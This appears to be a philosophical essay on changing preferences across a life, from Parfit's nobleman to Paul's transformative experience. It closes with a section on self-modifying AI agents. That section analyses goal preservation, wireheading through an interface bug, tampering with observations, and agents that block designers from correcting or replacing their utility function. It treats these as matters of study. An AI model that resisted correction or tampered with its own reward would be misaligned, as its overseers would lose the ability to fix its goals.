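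There is another reason why people might regret using these apps. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students who used TikTok wanted, on average, nearly $60 to leave it on their own for four weeks, but would have paid almost $30 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave together. A consistent person could give both answers, because being the only one off TikTok is worse than nobody using it. In that case each user harms the others by staying, and even Becker and Murphy could support a tax.

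## Parfit's nobleman and the prospective parent

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who expects to disagree with his later self about what is worth wanting, whereas a smoker's earlier and later selves disagree about a cigarette but would both rather be healthy than ill. The man is a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document, revocable only with his wife's consent, that will give the land away automatically. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is only "his corrupted later self".

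In middle age he does lose his ideals. He asks his wife to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise.

### What the wife owes, and to whom

Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it. Parfit compares this to the case of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. We make exceptions when something impairs a person's judgement, such as addiction in a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked us to keep from him, or the Sirens' song in the case of Ulysses. But the middle-aged Russian's judgement is unimpaired, and he has simply come to think that he should keep his land.

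Parfit believes the wife may still reasonably consider herself bound. He thinks a person's survival over time consists largely in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which can weaken. He first told the story in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), where he compared a person's life to a nation's history. Historians divide England's past into periods, such as Anglo-Saxon and medieval, when the connections between them are weak enough, and the wife can divide her husband's life in the same way. She made her promise to the young man, so only he could release her. Since he no longer exists, nobody can, just as nobody can release us from a promise to someone who has died. Parfit adds that she must sincerely see her husband this way, because otherwise a bank robber could say in the afternoon that only a past self had robbed the bank that morning.

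If the middle-aged landowner is a different person when it comes to the promise, he is also a different person when it comes to the inheritance, so the young man is giving away land that would have belonged to someone else. The young man can answer that the land ought to go to the peasants whoever inherits it, but this answer works only if he is right about who should have the land. A young reactionary who feared becoming a socialist could have signed a similar document and asked for the same promise, to make sure that the peasants got nothing.

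It is also unclear whether the wife's promise keeps its full force. Parfit thinks a commitment may weaken as the person who made it changes. If she has changed as much as her husband, the woman who made the promise is gone too. She also presumably owes something to the man she now lives with, who will be poor if she refuses him.

### Values and tastes

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reasons are timeless. If a man will be in Italy in six weeks, he will then have a reason to speak Italian, so he has a reason to study it now, whether or not he feels like it. If he ignored that reason, he would be treating his future as less real than his present. The young Russian's later self will want the land, so the young man might seem to have a reason now to keep it for that later self.

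Nagel did not draw this conclusion in every case. Parfit quotes his example of a man who now values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If the man regards both sets of values as preferences, and accepts a general principle that people should live in whatever style they choose, he should keep open the option of a respectable life. But he might be convinced that his later values are worthless and refuse to let them influence him. Nagel thought that even then the man would be appealing to timeless reasons, because he considers his present values valid for the future too.

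Parfit agrees that the man may refuse, but he thinks the man's reasons do depend on the time. The man is trying to follow the values that are valid at all times, and the best he can do is to follow those he now believes to be valid. Parfit uses this to argue against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to all of his present and future desires. If those desires rest on judgements about what is worth wanting, then under this theory the man must give what he finds contemptible as much weight as what he believes to be justified, which Parfit calls "clearly irrational".

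One objection is that the young man should defer to his older self, since people may grow wiser with age. Parfit replies that if the young man really believed a particular later opinion would be better justified, he would in effect hold it already. People's judgment can also get worse with age, and Parfit remarks that many poets choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected works.

Tastes and ambitions that don't rest on such judgements are different. From the age of 7 until he was 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if his desires later changed. He lost the desire without coming to think any less of poetry. It is hard to believe that his old desire gives him a strong reason to write poems in middle age. But if he can ignore a past desire because he no longer has it, Parfit asks, why must he give full weight to a future desire that he doesn't have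 yet? Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if he still feels like it then, so he has no reason to count that desire once it is gone. Parfit's desire to be a poet had no such condition, so a theorist who tells us to weigh all our desires equally must either count it or explain why the past matters less than the future.

A sceptic might say that the young Russian is arrogant to assume he is more likely to be right at twenty-five than at fifty. Parfit finds this argument somewhat persuasive, but he points out that it is just as arrogant for the man to assume he is more likely to be right than other thoughtful people. The argument would support giving weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as he is, including but not limited to his later self.

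Parfit's distinction allows the young man to sign. It also allows the older man to ask for the land back, because he too must act on the values he holds at the time. It can't help the wife choose between them. If she follows Parfit's advice, she will consult her own beliefs about who should own the land.

### Satisfaction in the life one leads

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, tries to rise above the quarrel by judging a whole life from no particular date. He imagines a man who achieves everything he set out to do in his youth and then, in old age, looks back on it with disgust. By the young man's values the life was prudent, and by the old man's it was a waste. Bricker thinks neither view is acceptable alone, so he averages them. If a person leads life *w*, his *timeless* utility for any life *x* is

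U<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*) = (1/*T*<sub>*w*</sub>) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> U<sub>*w*,*t*</sub>(*x*),

where *T*<sub>*w*</sub> is the length of *w* and U<sub>*w*,*t*</sub>(*x*) is his rating of *x* at time *t*.

He averages the ratings because adding them up would favor a life just for being longer. Suppose a man of fifty learns that he has an incurable cancer and can either die now or decline painfully for another year. The man has always rated the shorter life at 101 and the longer one at 100. With one rating for each year, the totals are 5,050 for the shorter life and 5,100 for the longer one, although he never preferred the longer one. The averages are 101 and 100, which match his preference for the shorter life.

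Bricker's average includes the past. In one example, a writer who has lived for the hope of posthumous fame stops caring about fame on his deathbed, with his masterpiece finished. Bricker holds that prudence still requires the writer to consider his earlier wish, because if asked in his youth whether his altered later self should decide, he would have said "definitely not!" Similarly, the older Russian would have to count his years as a socialist when judging his life.

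The question is harder when the choice itself will shape the preferences. Bricker imagines a pill that turns a man into the willing slave of a wicked master. The slave is miserable and rates his own life below zero, but the pill makes him prefer whatever actually happens, so he rates every alternative lower still. If prudence meant leading the life that one ranks first, taking the pill would be perfectly prudent. Bricker therefore compares how well each life satisfies the person who leads it and looks for the life *w* with the highest U<sub>*w*</sub>(*w*).

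A would-be philosopher has one job offer, in the Black Hills of Wyoming, and will otherwise drive a taxi in New York. He can't bear the thought of living in the country, and he would still feel that way as a taxi driver. In Wyoming he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies and be far more satisfied than he would be driving a taxi. Bricker advises him to take the job.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, reaches much the same view by showing that two natural principles contradict each other. By the first, a life is good for someone if she likes it when she leads it. By the second, one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. Suppose she would rate two lives like this, with positive numbers for liking and negative ones for disliking:

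| | Her rating of life 1 | Her rating of life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She prefers life 1 in both rows, so by the second principle it is better for her. But she would be indifferent to life 1 if she led it, and she would like life 2 if she led that, so by the first principle only life 2 is good for her. The two principles conflict here, because a life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is. The second principle also has a problem of its own, because it can rank three lives in a circle. In von Weizsäcker's example of the three baskets, someone used to either A or B prefers B to A. Likewise, someone used to either B or C prefers C to B, and someone used to either C or A prefers A to C.

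Bykvist gives up the second principle and compares the numbers on the diagonal. Life 2 gets 6 and life 1 gets 0, so life 2 is better. How she would have felt about a life she never led makes no difference. He applies this to someone who will wish to be single if married and married if single. If this person would dislike marriage but like single life despite wishing to be married, the single life is better.

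On Bricker's account, Change is better than Stay in the three-period choice. All three selves on Stay have values A and rate the whole course at 15. On Change, the first self rates it at 3 and the other two at 24, an average of 17. The account leaves out how an agent with values B would rate Stay, because she never exists on that course. Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, consult every state of mind a person could reach. Bricker considered and rejected a similar approach. He wrote that for every mistake he might have made, there is a possible version of him who made it, and he saw no reason to care what those versions would think of his life.

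Both accounts have trouble with another of Bricker's examples, a *complacency pill* that makes people delighted with whatever happens to them. Taking it seems prudent, since anyone who does will be more satisfied than before. Bricker replies that such a sharp break in someone's preferences is "tantamount to death", and that the happy person afterwards would not be the one who took the pill. But the philosopher who learns to love rodeos also changes a great deal, and Bricker wants to say that the philosopher survives. He suspects that survival comes in degrees and admits that a full theory would have to include them. Bykvist counts only preferences that are rational and authentic, which might exclude those the pill produces, but then someone must decide which changes are authentic.

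For simplicity, Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life. His theory compares a life as a philosopher with a life as a folk fiddler, but it doesn't apply to the Russian nobleman, whose values change partway through one life.

### Choosing without knowing

Bricker's philosopher can at least predict that Wyoming will suit him. Pettigrew writes that he struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He would dislike having less time for his friends. But he had seen friends who became parents come to value time with their child more than anything he could offer them, and he knew the same might happen to him.

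L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that such a person lacks knowledge he needs. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if nobody can know what it is like without having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what a person most cares about. Becoming a parent is often both. Becoming a vampire is also both in Paul's imaginary case, where you have one chance to do it. Your friends have all become vampires, and they tell you that they love it but that you can't understand why until you become one.

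In standard decision theory, a person needs a utility for each outcome before she can compare them. Paul thinks that most people who consider having a child want to base the decision on what their lives as parents would be like. The prospective parent can't know this in advance, so she can't assign it a utility. Imagining the experience won't help, and neither will her present preferences, since the experience may replace them. Paul concludes that she can choose rationally only if she instead asks whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, whatever the answer turns out to be.

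Many philosophers reply that the prospective parent can treat her future utility as one more thing she is unsure of. Suppose she believes, from talking to parents who used to be like her, that there is a 70% chance she would rate life with a child at 10 and a 30% chance she would rate it at 2. Life with a child then has an expected utility of 7.6, which she can compare with the 6 she expects from life without one. Paul objects that someone who decides this way treats herself as a member of a statistical group, so the decision is not authentically her own. Sarah Moss objects instead that we should act on what we know, and that statistics about other people don't give this woman knowledge about herself. Similarly, courts will not convict a man merely because most of the people at the scene were guilty.

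These worries seem overstated. Patients agree to operations because of survival rates, and nobody thinks their decisions are inauthentic or irrational. A prospective parent who ignored what other parents had told her would know even less about her future. What parenthood feels like is also probably not the only thing that matters to her. A woman who wants to give a home to a child who has none can have a good reason to adopt without knowing what being a parent will feel like.

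The vampires' testimony is also weak because becoming a vampire may have caused their enthusiasm, as the complacency pill would have. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised this problem for *nudges*, policies that steer people's choices without forbidding anything. One test for a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew explains that if the nudge leads someone into an experience that changes her values, she may approve only because of that change.

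His example of Deborah shows that approving of a choice later does little to prove it was right. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk, so she should obviously wait. But if she conceived now, she would come to love that particular child and would not wish she had had a different one. Deborah can easily predict what she will value, so even if we could answer all of Paul's doubts about knowledge, we would still have to decide whether to use her current ranking or her later one.

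### Growing into a value

Agnes Callard thinks the problem looks worse than it is because philosophers picture a single leap from old values to new ones. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes changes that a person works towards. For example, a student takes a class in classical music because she would like to care about the music more than she does. She can't fully explain what is good about it, since that is what she hopes to learn. She may need a good grade to keep going, but she would feel she had failed if she left with only the grade.

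Callard calls a reason like the music student's *proleptic*. Part of it is a motive she already has, such as getting a good grade, and part of it stands in for the better reason she expects to have once she loves the music. She considers her present appreciation defective and corrects it by the standards of the person she is trying to become. On this account, her later values guide the change from the beginning. Many parents come to their new values in a similar way, by spending years with other people's children and wondering what they themselves are missing.

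This gives a reason to prefer the later ranking in some cases but not in others. The young Russian doesn't aspire to become a contented landlord, and Deborah doesn't aspire to prefer a child with a fatal disease, so their later selves have no authority of this kind over them. But someone who joins a sect may also feel that the members see something she only half understands, and she may work just as hard to see it. Her state of mind may be exactly like the music student's. If we trust the student's later judgement and distrust the convert's, we are probably applying an outside standard, namely that music is worth loving and the sect's doctrine is not.

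### Pettigrew's weights

Pettigrew wants a rule that works without such a standard. In his theory a person uses her present beliefs about what is likely to happen, but combines the utilities of her past, present and future selves. The value of an act *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s* given *a*) × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> α<sub>*i*</sub> U<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*, *s*),

where U<sub>*i*</sub> is the utility function of self *i* and the weights α<sub>*i*</sub> add up to 1.

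Combining one self's beliefs with other selves' utilities creates a technical difficulty. Suppose a woman's later self would rate a job at 10 if the town is safe and at 0 if it isn't, and would be 90% sure that it is safe. The later self would then rate "the job" as a whole at 9. But if the woman now thinks the town is only 50% likely to be safe, she should rate the job at 5 on her later self's behalf. The answer depends on how finely she describes the outcomes. Pettigrew would have her include in the descriptions everything that any of her selves cares about, which here gives 5.

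Pettigrew's argument for averaging is easier to follow if each set of values is plotted as a point. Under values A, a period of Stay scores 5 and a period of Change scores 1, which gives the point (5, 1). Values B give the point (2, 8). A compromise at (7, 6) would be about 5.4 units from both points, whereas the plain average, (3.5, 4.5), is only about 3.8 units from both. For any compromise that is not a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to both sets of values.

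The argument assumes that each self wants the compromise to be close to its own numbers, but a self might care more about what the agent does. The rejected compromise rates Stay above Change, as values A do, while the average leads the agent to choose Change. An advocate for values A would therefore prefer the rejected compromise, even though it is further from A's numbers.

Even if we accept averaging, the verdict depends almost entirely on the weights. When both sets of values are used to judge both courses, Change wins as long as the weight *w* on the initial values is below 0.6. Pettigrew's rule counts only the selves who would exist on each course, so Stay is worth 15 whatever the weights, and Change wins only if the initial self gets less than about 43% of the weight. With equal weights for the three selves, Pettigrew's rule gives the same verdict as Bricker's.

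Pettigrew uses the case of Blandine to discuss how much weight a person should give to past selves. For years Blandine wanted to be a musician, but she has now abandoned the idea completely and wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place. Pettigrew thinks that a past self can earn some weight through sacrifices that benefit the present self, much as we can owe something to a benefactor. If the young Blandine gave up her evenings for music lessons and her present self still enjoys the benefits, she may owe some weight to her earlier wish to be a musician. Otherwise she can accept the university place without considering that wish.

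For future selves he starts from Parfit's idea that psychological connections weaken over time. If what matters in survival comes in degrees, it is reasonable to give less weight to a future self who is less closely connected to the present one. He also gives more weight to selves whose values are closer to present values, which helps with Aneri's choice between conservation work and the police. Suppose that her present values put conservation at 10 and police work at 6, and that an officer's values would put police work at 10.1. Police work then comes out ahead only if her present self gets less than about 2.4% of the weight. That could happen if she had forty-five years ahead of her and gave each year's self equal weight, since her present self would then get only 2.2%. If selves with unfamiliar values count for less, she stays in conservation.

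Weights of this kind change as the person who sets them changes. The young Russian gives little weight to the landowner he may become, so he signs away the land. Twenty-five years later, he gives little weight to his younger socialist self and asks for the land back. He applies the rule correctly both times. Arif Ahmed objected to Parfit that someone who discounts in this way can accept a series of trades, each attractive when offered, that leaves her worse off than if she had refused them all. Pettigrew replies that being open to exploitation does not make a person irrational, but even if he is right, the Russian's wife still has two conflicting instructions from her husband.

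Parfit's remarks about contemptible values raise another objection. If a woman foresees that she may become a racist, why should the racist have any say in what she does now? Pettigrew can answer that a self so far from her present values gets very little weight. He also rejects an outside standard, so differing from her present values is not enough to disqualify a later self. But a later self with little weight still has some say. Suppose the new values in the example get only 5% of the weight, but the agent would hold them fanatically and rate Change at 240 instead of 24. If both sets of values judge both courses, Change scores 14.85 and the other course 14.55. To exclude the racist altogether, the woman has to set the weight at zero, and she will need a reason that doesn't also exclude everyone else she might disagree with.

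In using the fanatic's 240, we also assume that we can compare her desires with the present self's. If we double all the B numbers, Change wins whenever *w* is below 0.75 instead of 0.6, just as if we had doubled the weight of values B relative to values A. The weights are therefore meaningful only once the scales are fixed. Pettigrew proposes fixing them by matching differences in strength of desire, as in Aneri's comparison of police work with ice cream. Bykvist is less worried, because we make such comparisons all the time. We understand what it means to say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. But to use the weighted average, we have to measure such differences, which is harder than understanding the claim.

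### The artist and the banker

Perhaps the choice of selves would matter less if we asked people to say more fully what they want. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* distinguishes two kinds of preference. A person's *limited* preferences are between situations, with her outlook held fixed. Her *extended* preferences are between combinations of a situation and an outlook, so they also cover what sort of person she would like to be. Two gourmets may enjoy all the same dishes, though one of them would gladly give up his taste for food to gain a taste for music.

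A change in limited preferences alone is not a problem for the theory. A woman who cares only about pleasure plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by that day she prefers steak. Her extended preferences ranked pleasure first all along, so we know steak is now better for her. Voorhoeve thinks a preference-based measure of welfare should use extended preferences, because people care deeply about keeping their commitments. Someone committed to art wants to go on caring about art, and a good friend takes steps to remain fond of her friends.

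Unfortunately, extended preferences also change. Voorhoeve imagines a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's outlook. On a scale from 0 for the worst combination to 1 for the best, the artist rates his present life at 0.8 and the banker's life at 0.3. If he became the banker without being coerced or deceived, he would rate that life at 1.

We could judge each life by the preferences he would have in it. The banker's life then scores 1 and the artist's 0.8, so anything that helps him remain an artist counts for less than whatever would turn him into a banker. This ignores his wish to shape his own outlook. We could instead judge both lives by his present preferences as an artist. The banker's life then scores 0.3 and the artist's 0.8, but if he does become a banker, we must go on telling a satisfied man that he is badly off by standards he has given up. Weighting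 the two outlooks by the time he spends with each doesn't solve the problem. After thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, he would supposedly benefit from evening classes to revive his love of art, even if he saw no value in them.

These numbers come from a scale that puts each outlook's best at 1 and its worst at 0, which is the method Pettigrew rejects. On another scale, the banker's satisfaction might be lower than the artist's. But the artist would still object to the first way of judging and the banker to the second, because each cares about which outlook he has, whatever the scale.

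Voorhoeve is looking for a public standard of welfare that a state could use to compare how well off its citizens are. He suggests replacing preference satisfaction with a list of things that people with very different outlooks recognise as good, such as health, leisure, family life and success in one's main pursuits. The list would also include whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. People usually object that a common list ignores what individuals think about their own lives. Voorhoeve answers that when extended preferences change, no measure can respect everything a person thinks about his own life, so the list may come as close as any.

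Judging by a list of goods is a reasonable compromise for a government. It is less useful to the artist, who may do about equally well on the list in either career. It also leaves out most of what the young Russian cared about. Keeping the estates would count as a benefit to him on a list of the goods in his own life, but he signed the document for the sake of the peasants.

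## An artificial agent that can rewrite its own goals

Parfit's nobleman expected his ideals to fade whatever he did, so he could only limit the damage. A computer program might have more control. If it can edit its own code, it can keep its goals or replace them. If those goals take the form of a utility function, we can work out which it will do. That depends on the function it uses to rate the future, so choosing this function is part of designing the program.

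### The argument for keeping a goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from change. He called this a *drive*, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers deliberately counteract it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain the reasoning with a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe. If it considers caring about thumbtacks instead, it can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips would result from each. Caring about thumbtacks would result in fewer, so it keeps its goal.

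This assumes that the system has a definite goal to protect. In *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript on the website Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro gives the example of a program that is supposed to play both chess and checkers. Before each action, it has to decide how much weight to give each game, and a utility function records those weights. He therefore expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals as well as protect them.

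Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite was useful. The program measures usefulness by a utility function included in its initial axioms. It can rewrite this function too, but only after proving that the change is useful by the current function. In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described a similar agent that chooses its own next program at every step, always picking one with the highest expected value.

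Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that such an agent will not modify itself. Another policy (a rule for choosing actions) could do strictly better than the agent's own only if, after at least one possible observation, its next choice were better than the agent's. But the agent's policy, by definition, always makes the best available choice, so no strictly better policy exists.

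Hibbard assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, because changing otherwise seems pointless. Without this assumption, the proof shows that one of the agent's best policies is to stay as it is, but it doesn't exclude an equally good policy that changes everything.

### Three ways to rate the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues removed that assumption in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In each period of their model, an agent acts on the world and picks the utility function it will have in the next period. It can pick any function that rates each period between 0 and 1, including its current one. Real agents would have less power over themselves, but if an agent with unlimited power does no harm with it, a weaker one won't either.

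Let *u*<sub>*t*</sub> be the agent's utility function at time *t*, and let γ, a number below 1, be its discount for each period of delay. Everitt and colleagues compare agents that maximise three different quantities:

- A *hedonistic* agent maximises the expected value of Σ γ<sup>*k*−*t*</sup> *u*<sub>*k*+1</sub>(*k*), so it rates each period *k* by the function it adopts in that period.
- An *ignorant* agent maximises the expected value of Σ γ<sup>*k*−*t*</sup> *u*<sub>*t*</sub>(*k*), so it rates every period by its present function, and it predicts the future as if its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
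- A *realistic* agent maximises the same sum as the ignorant one, but it predicts the future using the policies it will really have after any change.

One example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each period, depending on whether its move was legal and whether anyone has just won, and its initial utility equals the reward. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens.

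Suppose that γ is 0.9 and honest play earns an average of 0.6 a period. A constant amount per period is then worth ten times that amount in total, so honest play is worth 6. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to prefer a good move to a bad one, so suppose it would earn only 0.1 a period. Counting from the first period after the command takes effect, the three agents calculate as follows:

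| Agent | Honest play | Utility set to 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Type the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Play chess |

The hedonistic agent expects to give itself the top rating in every period. The ignorant agent rates the future by chess rewards, but it expects to play just as well after the command as before. Only the realistic agent both predicts that its future self would stop trying to win and counts this as a loss.

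Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold in general. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility of 1 for everything (Theorem 14), because the ratings then add up to 1/(1 − γ), the highest total the model allows. Foreseeing how badly it will behave makes no difference, since the agent will rate that behaviour at 1 too.

It is less clear what such an agent does afterwards. Everitt and colleagues worry that it might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect ratings, which could make it very hard to stop, but they also think it might not mind being switched off. Which of these happens presumably depends on whether the agent counts the periods after a shutdown as 1 or as 0.

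By Theorem 15, the ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans with the same actions in the world, even if one also changes the agent's future policy. It predicts the same future from both because it ignores the effect of that change. It may therefore damage itself by accident.

Theorem 16 covers the realistic agent and assumes that its initial policy is optimal. Suppose the agent considers switching to a policy that would act badly after one of the observations it might make next. In the model, the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the bad action lowers the expected value of switching below that of keeping the initial policy. An optimal agent therefore rejects the new policy. Any policy it does adopt acts optimally by the original utility function, so the same argument applies in every later period.

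The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, as long as it keeps acting equally well by its original utility function. Everitt and colleagues show that all its optimal policies meet this condition. Hibbard, without the assumption about ties, shows only that one safe optimal policy exists, which is a weak guarantee because the ignorant agent has one too.

### The economists' planners

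The ignorant agent resembles the economists' naive planner, and the realistic agent resembles their sophisticated planner. The ignorant and realistic agents both use initial evaluation. The hedonistic agent uses real-time evaluation, under which Change scored 17 and Stay scored 15 in the three-period example.

The comparison has limits, however, because Strotz's saver changes his ranking simply as time passes. Foreseeing the change doesn't prevent it, so he must either bind himself or settle for a plan he will keep. The agents in the model discount at a constant rate and acquire new utility functions only by choosing them. The realistic chess player therefore doesn't need to bind itself, because it can decline to type the command.

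The ignorant agent also makes a different mistake from the naive drug user in Hammond's tree. The drug user wrongly expects to stop, which gives him a reason to start, while the ignorant agent's mistake gives it no reason either to change itself or not to. The hedonistic agent, as Everitt and colleagues define it, knows what it will value but assumes that its present policy will choose its actions, a combination found in neither kind of planner.

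The 10 in the table is no evidence that the hedonistic agent becomes better off. A function that rates everything at 1 describes the same preferences as one that rates everything at 0, since an agent with either is indifferent between all outcomes. The gamble method can't put such an agent on a scale, because its best outcome is no better than its worst. The hedonistic agent does maximise these numbers, so the theorem correctly predicts what it will do. The agent's command is an extreme version of Bricker's complacency pill.

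Miller and colleagues would describe the hedonistic agent differently. They discuss *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its own measure of success, and argue that the agent's designers were wrong about its goal. The goal was always a high number, and chess was only one way to get it. On this description, the agent's goal doesn't change when it types the command. Stigler and Becker treated changes of taste similarly. The description is consistent, but it doesn't help a designer who wanted a chess player.

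### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

The realistic agent keeps its goal because its designers made it rate the future by its present utility function. Some philosophers doubt that rationality alone requires an agent to keep its goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent is irrational in the relevant sense only if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. On this view, an agent that gives up a goal isn't irrational in that sense, because it no longer has the goal when it fails to take the means to it.

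In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. The paper replies that means–ends rationality doesn't forbid her to set herself up to fail at a goal she will no longer have.

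Who is right seems to depend on what Marian wants. Some desires, like the wish for a moonlight swim in Parfit's example, are only for what happens while the person still has them. If Marian's desire for a blue wall is like this, the button is useless to her. But if she wants the wall to be blue even after she stops caring about it, she has a clear reason to press the button. The paperclip machine is like Marian in this second case, because its utility function counts paperclips regardless of what the machine will later want.

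The paper shows that Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to every conceivable goal, but not that AI systems will readily give up their goals. Southan says in the discussion that he isn't predicting they will. He also finds it plausible, as his critic suggests, that developers will build systems that rate the future by their present goals, because people roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't.

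### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows how each of its actions will change it. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which is also a kind of self-modification. The theorem wouldn't apply to a rover that didn't expect the damage.

The theorem also holds only along the path the agent actually takes. A new policy may contain terrible instructions for situations the agent will never reach by following it. This is harmless in the model, but it would matter if a hardware fault put a real machine into one of those situations.

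The theorem also doesn't stop the agent from tampering with what it observes. The chess player's utility is its reward, so even a realistic agent might reprogram the chessboard to report wins that never happened. Ring and Orseau studied agents given a "delusion box" that could alter their observations, and argued that several kinds of agent would use it. Hibbard's remedy is to define utility by the state of the world, as the agent infers it, instead of by what the agent sees. In one of his examples, the agent scores when its action matches the next value of a variable that it observes directly and can predict in three periods out of four. It averages 0.875 a period if it keeps watching the variable and 0.5 if it blocks its view, so it has a reason not to delude itself.

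Even where the theorem applies fully, it does not show whether the goal was worth having. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes an imaginary AI system that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it reflects on this preference, it approves, because having the preference leads to more giant cheesecakes. An AI system with an excellent goal would approve of its own goal for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues admit that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its initial utility function. It may also stop exploring its surroundings if exploration lowers its expected utility, and then never discover that it has misunderstood them.

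### Learning what to value

One might hope to avoid this by building an agent that is unsure what to value and learns as it goes. Hibbard describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each. It rates a history *h* by the mixture

U(*h*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> P(*u*<sub>*i*</sub> given *h*) × *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*h*).

The designer has fixed in advance how the probabilities depend on the history, so U is one fixed function of the history. The agent's values may appear to change because the probabilities change as it observes more, but its later ratings still come from applying the original function to the evidence it has seen.

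In Omohundro's two games, suppose the designer will soon name the game he wants, and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that he will say chess and a 40% chance that he will say checkers. The agent always wins the game it plays. If its utility function gives 1 for winning whichever game the designer names, then listening to him is worth 1 a period and ignoring him to play chess is worth 0.6, so the agent listens.

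Suppose instead that its function gives 0.6 for a win at chess and 0.4 for a win at checkers, and that the designer's answer will replace this with a function that counts only the game he names. A realistic agent judges both options by its current function. If it blocks the replacement, it can always play chess, for 0.6 a period. If it allows the replacement, it will play chess 60% of the time and checkers 40%, which is worth 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. So it blocks the replacement, although the designer meant only to tell it what he wanted.

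The first agent treats the designer's answer as information, like a forecast that leads someone to put her umbrella back, while the second treats it as a threat to its goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the second case, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. An agent with the fixed mixture avoids this problem, but it will protect its rule for learning from evidence even if the designer chose a bad one, just as it would protect any other fixed function.

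### Agents that make small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) ask what happens if the agent's choices are only close to the best. They define an ε-*optimiser* as an agent whose choice is always worth at most ε less than the best one available.

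Suppose the chess player is realistic but has an ε of 0.1, so it may accept any plan worth at least 5.9 instead of 6. One such plan is to play honestly for 38 periods and have a constant utility of 1 from period 39 onwards. In period 39, the value of the agent's remaining prospects falls from 6 to 1, a loss of 5. Discounted to period 1, that loss is only 0.9<sup>38</sup> × 5, or about 0.09, which is within the agent's tolerance. An agent that couldn't modify itself would have to choose again in period 39 and would then reject a loss of 5. By then, the self-modifying agent has handed control to a policy that no longer has this tolerance.

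In general, if the agent loses δ at time *t*, the loss is worth γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>δ at the start. An ε-optimiser can accept this only if it is no more than ε. Since nobody can lose more than the maximum possible total, Theorem 7 of Tětek and colleagues limits the expected loss at time *t* to

min(ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.1 in the first period, rises to about 1 by period 23, and reaches its maximum of 10 by period 45. Heavier discounting makes the limit rise faster, and with γ = 0.5 it doubles every period until it reaches its maximum for that γ. When ε is zero, the agent loses nothing, which agrees with Theorem 16.

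Whether this counts as a failure depends on the period from which we judge it. Almost nothing has gone wrong according to the agent's discounted evaluation in period 1, but someone with the same utility function who relies on the agent in period 39 will see a disaster. Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may have included the discount only to make the calculations manageable, not because they thought the later period mattered less.

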